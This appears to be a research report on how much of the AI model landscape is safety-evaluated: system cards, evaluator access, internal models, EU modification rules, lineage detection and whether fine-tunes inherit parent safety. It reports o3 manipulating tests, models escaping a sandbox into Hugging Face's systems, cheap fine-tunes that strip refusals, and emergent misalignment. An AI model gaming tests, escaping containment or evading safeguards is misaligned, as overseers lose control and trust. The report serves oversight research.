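All of this depends on the light tests detecting the change, and the code exempts them from the quality requirements for a full assessment. A developer that chose undemanding tests, or ran them infrequently, would rarely have a reason to do a full assessment. The code commits developers to running light tests, whereas OpenAI's framework states only that the company may run them. That wording may just be legal caution, but it means nobody could use the framework to show that OpenAI had skipped a test.

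### Releases without a full report

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. When the model reached ChatGPT the following month, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed.

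Critics disagreed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more important.

OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, because if the more capable o3 stayed below the thresholds, GPT-4.1 probably did too. It is much weaker for propensity, because a less capable model can still be more likely to misbehave. The security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 in about 1,000 simulated cases and found that it strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding faults, but a rule that triggers testing based only on capability would have missed the problem.

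Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. The company said it had already tested the model and that the release was experimental. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the model card very sparse.

If Google had tested the version it released, there was no coverage debt in the strict sense. But nobody outside the company could see the results for those three weeks, so a business deciding whether to use the model couldn't take them into account.

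Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which would have required a written case on the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. However, the company said that ruling out that the model had crossed this threshold was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A developer that doubts its own judgement of capability can set a lower trigger for such reports, though it will then have to write more of them.

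### Whether the tested version is the released one

A published result may not come from the version that users get, and for capability tests this is partly deliberate. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, which can mean making a separate variant. These tests don't measure how often the public version refuses, so that has to be tested separately.

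Testing early checkpoints is more of a problem. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also says it gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5.

Starting early gives testers more time and lets the developer fix what they find, but further training may change the model after the test. A result counts towards evaluation coverage if it comes from a launch candidate that the company released unchanged. This excludes results from earlier checkpoints, even if they turn out to predict the released model's behaviour well. Readers of a system card can only tell the two kinds of result apart if the card states which version each tester had.

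Even when testers have the right version, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Time and access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have had to choose between testing early and testing the final version, partly because they get little time. In April 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had less time with o3 and the smaller o4-mini than with o1. METR expected that more effort at eliciting the models' abilities would produce higher scores. It had also caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

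In July 2026, Axios reported that outside evaluators still had test windows of a few days and shared, rate-limited connections. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both limits to access being voluntary. Companies can stop letting outsiders test unreleased models, so "you have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios.

Evaluators can test a public model without the company's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and notes whether the developer took part. Of the nine entries from March 2023 to early April 2025, seven were partnerships. The other two, done without any company involvement, tested V3 and R1, open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

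METR evaluated GPT-4.5 in partnership with OpenAI and published its report on the day of the model's release. Its report on R1 came out about six weeks after the model, by which time interest in a typical open model has faded. Testing without the developer's permission keeps an evaluator independent, but the results come too late to affect the release.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

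OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will work on site in a secure environment to examine the behaviour of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

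These assessors should be able to settle questions that outsiders could only guess at, such as which checkpoint produced a result or whether a minor update was tested at all. They will not greatly increase the number of fully assessed versions, because each works within a scope agreed with the company and a few specialists can't examine every update in depth. Their access still depends on the company's consent, so Chan's worry about staying on good terms applies to them too.

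### Versions used only inside companies

A rule whose deadlines run from public release doesn't cover models that are never released publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible.

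OpenAI's 2025 framework covered powerful agents that only staff use, but someone first had to recognise how powerful they were. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A trigger based on capability fails in this situation because the developer's mistaken estimate also determines how closely it examines the model.

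OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on all models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation required. It runs whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so it can catch some of what a missed test would have found, but only once the model has started to misbehave.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case, also from July, involving a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Trying the model on a few employees first was clearly better than releasing it, but it still exposed those employees to failures that the tests did not cover.

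In November OpenAI set out a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research in an isolated environment to use by staff, and another before its release to the public. OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

Before that step, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see what the model tends to do in ordinary work. The filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons are the same as those for the public.

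Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes results in a system card and reviews any warnings from staff use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. An internal version can therefore have current, relevant test results of its own that nobody outside the company ever sees.

Anthropic's policy also covers some internal models. If the company determines that one could pose risks of serious misbehaviour or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. Staff may have been using the model for some time before then. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must also include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

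Outsiders have had some access to internal models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' written reasoning. It prepared a private report for each company, and the companies had the right to approve the use of non-public evidence.

Some evaluators want testing to start earlier still. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI has moved partly towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. These are initial guidelines, and OpenAI describes the full version, a rigorous argument like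 those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Internal versions would barely affect a measure of coverage based on the number of versions or users, but they could matter a great deal in one weighted by possible harm. A research model may not have finished its safety training, and it can run at a scale that no ordinary customer would pay for. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

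## When a changed model counts as a new one

Coverage depends on what counts as one model. If a developer releases ten versions of a model and tests one, it can claim to have tested its only model, while a critic can object that the other nine have no results of their own. Evaluators can distinguish models by their weights, origin or behaviour.

### Weights, origin and behaviour

Under the strictest rule, two files contain the same model only if all their weights are identical. Anyone with both files can check this by comparing their hashes, which are short codes that change if any part of a file does. The definition of evaluation coverage starts from this rule and adds settings and safeguards. But the weights rule treats all changes alike, so rounding one weight in its last decimal place makes a new model, and so does training a chatbot to help with fraud. Outsiders also can't apply the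 rule to hosted models, because the provider keeps the files.

Counting by origin treats a model and everything made from it as one model, much as people speak of "Llama" or "Qwen". This keeps the numbers manageable, but it can hide a backlog of untested models. If IBM's Granite 3.1 and its derivatives counted as one model, testing only IBM's original would give 100% coverage by number instead of 0.7%.

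Under a behavioural criterion, two versions count as the same model if they score similarly enough on a chosen set of tests. This criterion is the closest to what matters for safety, but applying it requires running the tests people hoped to avoid.

| Case | By weights | By origin | By behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | New model | Same as its parent | Probably the same, but only a test can confirm it |
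| Merge of two models | New model | Belongs to both parents' families | Unknown until somebody tests it |
| Fine-tune that removes refusals | New model | Same as its parent | Similar capability, different propensity |

Counting by origin does the most harm with a fine-tune that helps with crimes, because it would give that model the clean record of a parent that refuses. If we count by behaviour, the answer depends on what was tested. The parent's capability results may still be a good guide to what the fine-tune can do, but its refusal results are useless for predicting what the fine-tune will refuse.

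Small differences in behaviour can also add up over generations. Suppose two versions count as the same model if their refusal rates differ by no more than 3 percentage points, and each generation refuses 3 points less often than its parent. Every child then counts as the same model as its parent, but after five generations the refusal rate has fallen by 15 points. To avoid this, evaluators would have to compare each version with the last properly tested one.

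The safest way to measure coverage is to count each distinct set of weights as a separate model, because then no untested version is counted as tested. A model's origin helps predict which untested versions will behave alike, and behavioural tests show whether the prediction was right.

### What "model" means in the EU code

EU law mixes these approaches. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The heaviest duties, including safety evaluations, apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

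Developers of such models can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. In its glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "model" to cover all the versions that together create the model's systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, any of those with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a developer must also count any other version that adds to the risk. Where the code compares one model with another, however, "model" means a single version, since a comparison between two collections of versions would have no definite answer.

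This is a sensible order of priority for a developer with limited time. The most advanced versions reveal the most about what a model can do, those without safeguards approximate what a successful attacker would have, and the widely used ones affect the most people. But a developer could follow the code in full and still leave most of its versions without test results of their own. An older, rarely used version with weak safeguards falls outside all three groups, and the developer need not test it unless it contributes to systemic risk.

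### The one-third rule

The code does not specify when a changed model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that depends on who makes the change.

For the original provider, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. It includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, stresses that the provider's own later work never creates a new model. In principle, a company could use more computation for later training than for pre-training and still legally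 have the same model.

An update can require new tests even though the model keeps its legal identity, because the provider must keep assessing systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle.

Anyone else who changes the model is a downstream modifier. In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It can be unclear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the provider's own service. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may matter in such cases.

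A modifier whose changes make a model count as a new one has to document the changes but not the whole model. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, a fixed threshold replaces the relative one. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations and can produce language, or images or video from text.

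### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the line

For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to change the weights.

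Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, or several million words, therefore takes about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 operations.

A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, which is some 800,000 times as much. But that threshold applies only if the original model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot estimate the compute used to train it. If the modifier knows that the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, it can calculate that the original training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is then a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. Both calculations use the same number of weights, so the modifier exceeds the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

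| Situation | Threshold, in operations | Tokens needed to reach it | Multiple of the 10-million-token fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion | About 800,000 |
| Original known to have used 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 500,000 |
| No systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion | About 7,900 |

In the last row, if the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens but the modifier has no way of knowing that, the modifier reaches the threshold after using about 0.5% of the original compute instead of 33%. Modifiers therefore have no incentive to avoid finding out how much compute the original used.

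Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a modifier who calculates a share of 30% might have used anywhere from 21% to 39%. This margin makes no difference for ordinary fine-tunes, which are thousands of times below the threshold.

Quantization needs little or no training, so it doesn't come close to the threshold either. Merges are harder to classify. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computation, but the guidelines count the training behind the combined weights toward a merged model's total compute. A merge is far below the threshold if only the averaging counts as the modification. If the second parent's training counts too, merging two models trained with equal compute uses 100% of the original compute, and whoever merges them becomes a provider. The guidelines don't explicitly cover this case.

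They also do not add up the work of successive modifiers. If three people in turn each add 30% to the compute that has gone into a model so far, the total grows to about 2.2 times the original (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), but on a literal reading of the rule, none of them becomes a provider.

### Arguments over the high threshold

The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the compute threshold for now and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. In its answers to common questions, it defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A small company can work out how much compute a modification will use before starting, without hiring evaluators or guessing what they will find.

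A much lower threshold would also cover far more models. The code suggests 20 business days of evaluation for each of the most advanced models. At that rate, evaluating the 134,553 derivatives of Qwen alone would take about 2.7 million business days. Most would not need such thorough evaluation, but even a light test of each, with paperwork, would heavily burden people who often work alone and unpaid.

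The objection is that behaviour can change with far less compute. The Commission plausibly assumes that a modification using a third of the original compute will change a model significantly, but that doesn't mean a smaller one won't. Training compute gives some indication of how much a model could have learned, but very little of what it was taught. A short fine-tune can remove a model's refusals, and the uncensored models that Sokhansanj tested complied with unsafe requests far more often than unaltered ones.

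Under the guidelines, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk changed significantly. The Commission could therefore treat the maker of a dangerous fine-tune as a provider even if the fine-tune used very little compute. But the more often it did so, the less everyone else could rely on the figure.

A better reply is that the original developer should anticipate small modifications. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk, which suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. The code also lists vulnerability to the removal of safeguards as a possible source of risk. For the most advanced open-weight models, this is a fair division of labour, because the developer can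 remove the model's refusals before release and measure what it will then do.

It doesn't help much with smaller models. By the formula, a model with 8 billion weights, the most common size among the uncensored models, would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Unless the Commission designated such a model as having systemic risk, neither its developer nor the person who removed its refusals would have to evaluate it for those dangers.

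The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have no compute threshold. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change counts as a "substantial modification" depending on whether it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose and whether the provider planned for it in the original assessment. A retailer has probably made a substantial modification if it also uses its applicant-ranking tool to decide on staff promotions and feeds it new kinds of data. Lowering the shortlist cut-off is harder to classify, because it may change the risks without changing any code or training data.

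This approach is better at catching important changes that take little effort to make, though it can still miss some. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into others used to guide anaesthesia and monitor patients for deterioration. A planned update to the first system might not count as substantial, yet it could push the others outside the range in which they were validated. The approach also needs an original assessment as a baseline, which Schnurr notes general-purpose systems usually lack.

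### Changes in 2026

The one-third rule appears not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the year's amendments to the Act, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, but no change to the rule. There also seems to be no new edition of the guidelines. Although the summary gives 2026 dates for them, the European Commission's page still listed only the text of 18 July 2025 when checked in May.

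The threshold for systemic risk, currently 10^25, may change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising it to 10^26 would also raise the fixed threshold for modifiers of systemic-risk models tenfold.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a modifier who disputes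 the one-third rule could still win in court.

### When nobody knows the parent

A modifier knows which model they started from, but other people often don't. More than 60% of models on Hugging Face record no parent, according to a measurement Horwitz and colleagues made while building the Model Atlas, a map of family relationships among models (cited in *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Some of those models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, so the share with missing information must be lower. Even when an uploader names a parent, nobody routinely checks the claim.

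Disputes over whether one model was built from another can be hard to settle. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely certain weights varied from layer to layer. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. When evaluators find a safety fault in one model, they can't tell which others may have inherited it unless they know how the models are related.

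### Inferring parentage from weights

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, released in July 2026, to make such comparisons routine. The tool first reads the header of a model's file, which lists each block of weights with its size and position. Developers name these blocks differently, so the tool relabels them by role. It then uses the role and layer number to choose 32 stretches of 16,384 weights from each of the main blocks, or about half a million weights per block. Because the choice doesn't depend on the weights' values, the tool samples any two models of the same shape in the same places. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes in around two minutes, rather than the full file of about 15 gigabytes.

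Next, the tool compares the samples with stored ones from 37 well-known base models, using four measures:

- how the spread of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer, the measure used in the Pangu dispute;
- the short lists of numbers that scale or shift signals inside the model;
- the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated;
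- the singular values of some blocks, which summarise a table of numbers in a way that survives reordering its rows and columns.

For each candidate, a statistical model combines the four measures into a probability that the model being checked derives from it. If one measure is unavailable, the tool fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so that missing data can't count as evidence of a match. The tool reports a positive match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and a possible family connection between 0.50 and 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold for a match high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

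A test of modelDNA covered 15 models whose publishers had documented the parents, with eight candidate parents for each. For the 13 models of kinds the tool is designed to handle, it ranked the true parent first every time, with a probability of at least 0.94. The highest probability among 107 wrong pairings was 0.66, so there were no false matches. The other two models were known difficult cases. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48. It returned no verdict on a copy in a tightly packed 4-bit format, although it ranked the true parent first.

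Thirteen successes are encouraging but don't establish how often the tool would fail across the whole hub. Even if the 13 had been a random sample, a failure rate of up to about 20% would be consistent with the result.

Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. The tool mislabelled Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, as a quantized copy because the two models' weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. A real 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored only 0.998 against its parent, so by this measure compression had changed the weights more than fine-tuning had. A fine-tune that removes refusals could therefore look like a harmless compressed copy. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that the tool cannot reliably separate light fine-tunes from copies at 4 bits or below.

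The tool can also estimate the recipe for a merge. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the merged model's samples are roughly the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

Here y is the merged model's samples, each x is one parent's samples, and each a is that parent's share. The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base, so they are almost identical and an ordinary fit would be unreliable. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 lets the tool work with the differences between the parents instead. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Somebody has to supply the list of possible parents, and the shares can be misleading if a true parent is missing from it.

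People who want to hide a model's origin can defeat three of the four measures by rearranging its weights without changing how it behaves. The singular values are meant to catch this, but Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that the tool can withstand a determined attacker.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, even when nobody is hiding it, because no weights pass from the teacher model to the student. For example, the weights of DeepSeek's fine-tune of a Qwen model could link it to Qwen but not to the larger model whose text it was trained on. Detecting that link would require comparing how the models behave. PhyloLM builds family trees from models' outputs alone, while REEF compares their internal activity on the same inputs, which requires running both models. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to add methods of this kind and label them experimental.

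## Whether a parent model's safety results hold for its derivatives

Few derivatives are tested for safety themselves, so people who use one often rely on tests of its parent. Inheritance is the assumption that the parent's results also hold for the derivative. OpenAI relies on this assumption for minor updates. The EU's one-third rule has a similar effect, because under it hardly anyone who modifies a model has to evaluate the result. If the assumption is sound, most of the coverage debt on public hubs matters little, because the untested versions behave much like their tested relatives.

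### The inheritance argument

The argument has three premises:

- Evaluators tested the parent and found it acceptable.
- The derivative differs little from the parent.
- Small differences in training leave the tested property almost unchanged.

If all three are true, the derivative is probably acceptable too. The argument is plausible because most fine-tuning is much smaller in scale than the original training.

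However, a small change to the weights guarantees a small change in behaviour only under a further condition:

|S(θ + Δ) − S(θ)| ≤ L × ‖Δ‖

Here θ is the parent's weights, Δ is the change to them, and ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of that change. S is the score on a safety test, and L is the most that S can change per unit of change in the weights. It is safe to assume that a derivative inherits the parent's result if L is small. Nothing in the design of language models ensures that L is small, and some kinds of training change the score much more than others.

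In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared 20 public models with the official chat model of the same family. A Qwen derivative trained to use software tools differed from its parent by only 0.1% in one block of weights halfway through the network. Yet its score for refusing harmful requests rose by 18.5 points, and its score for answering harmless ones fell by 29.7. A much larger Qwen derivative, trained to write code, differed by 9.3% in the equivalent block, but both scores fell by about 4 points or less.

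One block can't represent a whole model, and some derivatives change only other parts of the network. But comparing how the models represent refusal internally was not much better at predicting which derivatives had lost the most. Among 12 small models, this measure's rank correlation with the overall loss was only about −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. A derivative can therefore be very close to its parent by these measures and still behave differently.

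### Capabilities

A parent's safety results carry over to its derivatives most reliably when they measure capabilities. A short fine-tune contains too little text to teach a model much science, and it often reduces the model's general ability. In all four groups of models that Han and Takahashi examined, derivatives scored an average of 8.5 to 13.4 points lower than their parents on knowledge and reasoning. If careful evaluators find that a parent can't help a beginner make a weapon, most of its derivatives probably can't either, so the parent's result serves as an upper limit on their capability.

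That limit is only as reliable as the evaluators' methods for eliciting what the model can do. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. The smallest Llama model answered 19.3% of a set of school science questions correctly before fine-tuning and 68.6% after training on 2,201 similar questions.

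Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The parent must often have failed to answer in the required form, and the fine-tune probably brought out knowledge the parent already had. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights similarly improved from 23.7% to 77.7% on more advanced science questions. An evaluator who only prompted these parents would have badly underestimated their derivatives. Fine-tuning the parents as part of the assessment would have prevented this error.

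Some derivatives can do more than their parents. Their makers may have trained them on a large body of specialist text, merged them with a stronger model, or given them new tools. Specialisation can also introduce weaknesses. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a security model that beat its parent on ordinary tests but missed some disguised malicious scripts that the parent caught.

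### Refusals and other propensities

Propensities are much less stable. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, by fine-tuning it on ten examples at a cost of less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though by less.

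The ten-example attack requires someone who wants to remove the safeguards, as the makers of uncensored models do. Most people who fine-tune a model do not want to, so the finding about harmless data matters more for whether a parent model's safety results hold for its derivatives. Later studies have complicated that finding.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested each of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. They started from a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion, and trained each on two general-purpose datasets of 14,624 questions and answers, neither of which contained safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data.

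Every fine-tuned model complied with more of the requests than its parent did, whichever dataset it was trained on. After four passes through one dataset, Llama might comply with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the random seed, although some of that gap may come from chance in how a model words its answers. A result for one fine-tune is therefore only a rough guide to another fine-tune of the same parent on the same data.

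To find the cause, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This version complied with unsafe requests much less often than the one trained on human-written answers, so new content seems to do more damage than the fine-tuning process.

These results may not apply to every finished chat model. The paper describes both parents as trained to follow instructions, but it links to versions without that training. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the resulting models complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original. OpenAI probably applies extra safety measures to models that customers fine-tune, so derivatives may inherit their parent's safety more reliably on a hosted service than on a public hub.

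Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the same Canadian research council, found more mixed results a year later. They gave their fine-tuned models 1,840 unsafe requests and used Llama Guard, an automated judge, to label the answers. Practitioners usually keep the checkpoint that does best at its task, so the table compares that checkpoint with its parent.

| Share of answers labelled harmful | Parent | After maths | After advanced science | After school science | After yes/no reading questions |
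|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five, though several of the changes were tiny. The two highest figures are unreliable because Llama Guard labelled many meaningless replies unsafe. Training on school science questions had taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, and they often did so even when asked for help with a crime.

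The choice of benchmark could also reverse the conclusion. After training on maths, the larger Llama model was safer than its parent on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. Fine-tuning often changes a model's measured safety, and the size and even the direction of the change are hard to predict.

Checking fine-tuning data for harmful content doesn't ensure that a derivative stays as safe as its parent. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After training on 1,000 ordinary examples, the models' average scores ranged from 1.00 to 1.69 across three benchmarks, close to their behavior before fine-tuning. The researchers then created another 1,000 examples that looked harmless but were meant to weaken refusals. Models trained on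 these averaged 1.92 to 2.82, although an automated filter had flagged none of the examples.

One of these altered models refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% for its parent, so ordinary users would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Since the researchers designed the data to have this effect, the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by accident. The ordinary examples did little harm, which is some reassurance for people who fine-tune on everyday data.

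Safety can also change between a developer's own versions of a model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve variants of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer has released checkpoints from each stage of training. Before any chat training, the model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the requests in the AILuminate benchmark. The rate fell to 4.8% after the first stage of chat training, then rose to 9.8% by the end of the later stages. Relying on the result from that first stage would have understated the finished model's rate of unsafe answers by about half.

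A parallel series of OLMo 3 models, trained to reason at length before answering, ended at 15.3%. The two series used different data and had different aims, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The researchers also tested four sizes of Qwen3 that let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. At every size, unsafe answers were more common with reasoning on, rising from 31.7% to 40.8% in one case, though the difference for the largest model could be due to chance. A model may therefore need a new propensity test when its settings change, even if its weights stay the same.

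### Emergent misalignment

Most of these tests measure whether a model helps with plainly harmful requests, but fine-tuning can also cause problems that such requests don't reveal. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and in some it argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

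Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training a model on a narrow task. In one experiment, a model trained on examples of flawed code became hostile. A control model was trained on the same code, but in its examples the user had asked for the code for a computer security class, and that model did not become hostile. The assistant's implied intentions seem to have mattered more than the code itself.

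Other researchers have since reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, including models with as few as half a billion weights. Scientists at OpenAI found that they could largely reverse it by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. But someone has to notice the change before they can repair it, and a refusal benchmark could easily miss it because the model trained on flawed code still refused many openly harmful requests.

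Emergent misalignment is harder to predict than to reproduce. Wang and colleagues studied a related way in which the effects of narrow training spread, and they still have no measure that predicts whether an arbitrary dataset will cause it. The datasets in the original experiments were also unusually bad. Emergent misalignment is a reason to ask what a derivative was trained on, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tunes often become hostile.

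### An audit of public derivatives

Laboratory studies use fine-tunes that the researchers made themselves. Han and Takahashi's November 2026 audit examined models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. The audit began with 2,688 tagged fine-tunes and adapters from four popular families of small language models. A keyword search of the model cards narrowed these to 1,298, and an automated check found safety-related aims or measures in only 147 of those.

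The researchers chose 14 of the best-documented models for the main study, nine from the Llama 3.2 family and five from Qwen3. Each group included the official chat model that served as its reference. They tested the models with 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks, but reserved about 60% of the prompts for building a safety patch and based the main scores on the rest.

The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests a model complied with, averaged over five benchmarks. Separate scores cover misuse for cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The Llama chat model's safety score was only 55.8, so even a derivative that behaved exactly like it would not have been very safe.

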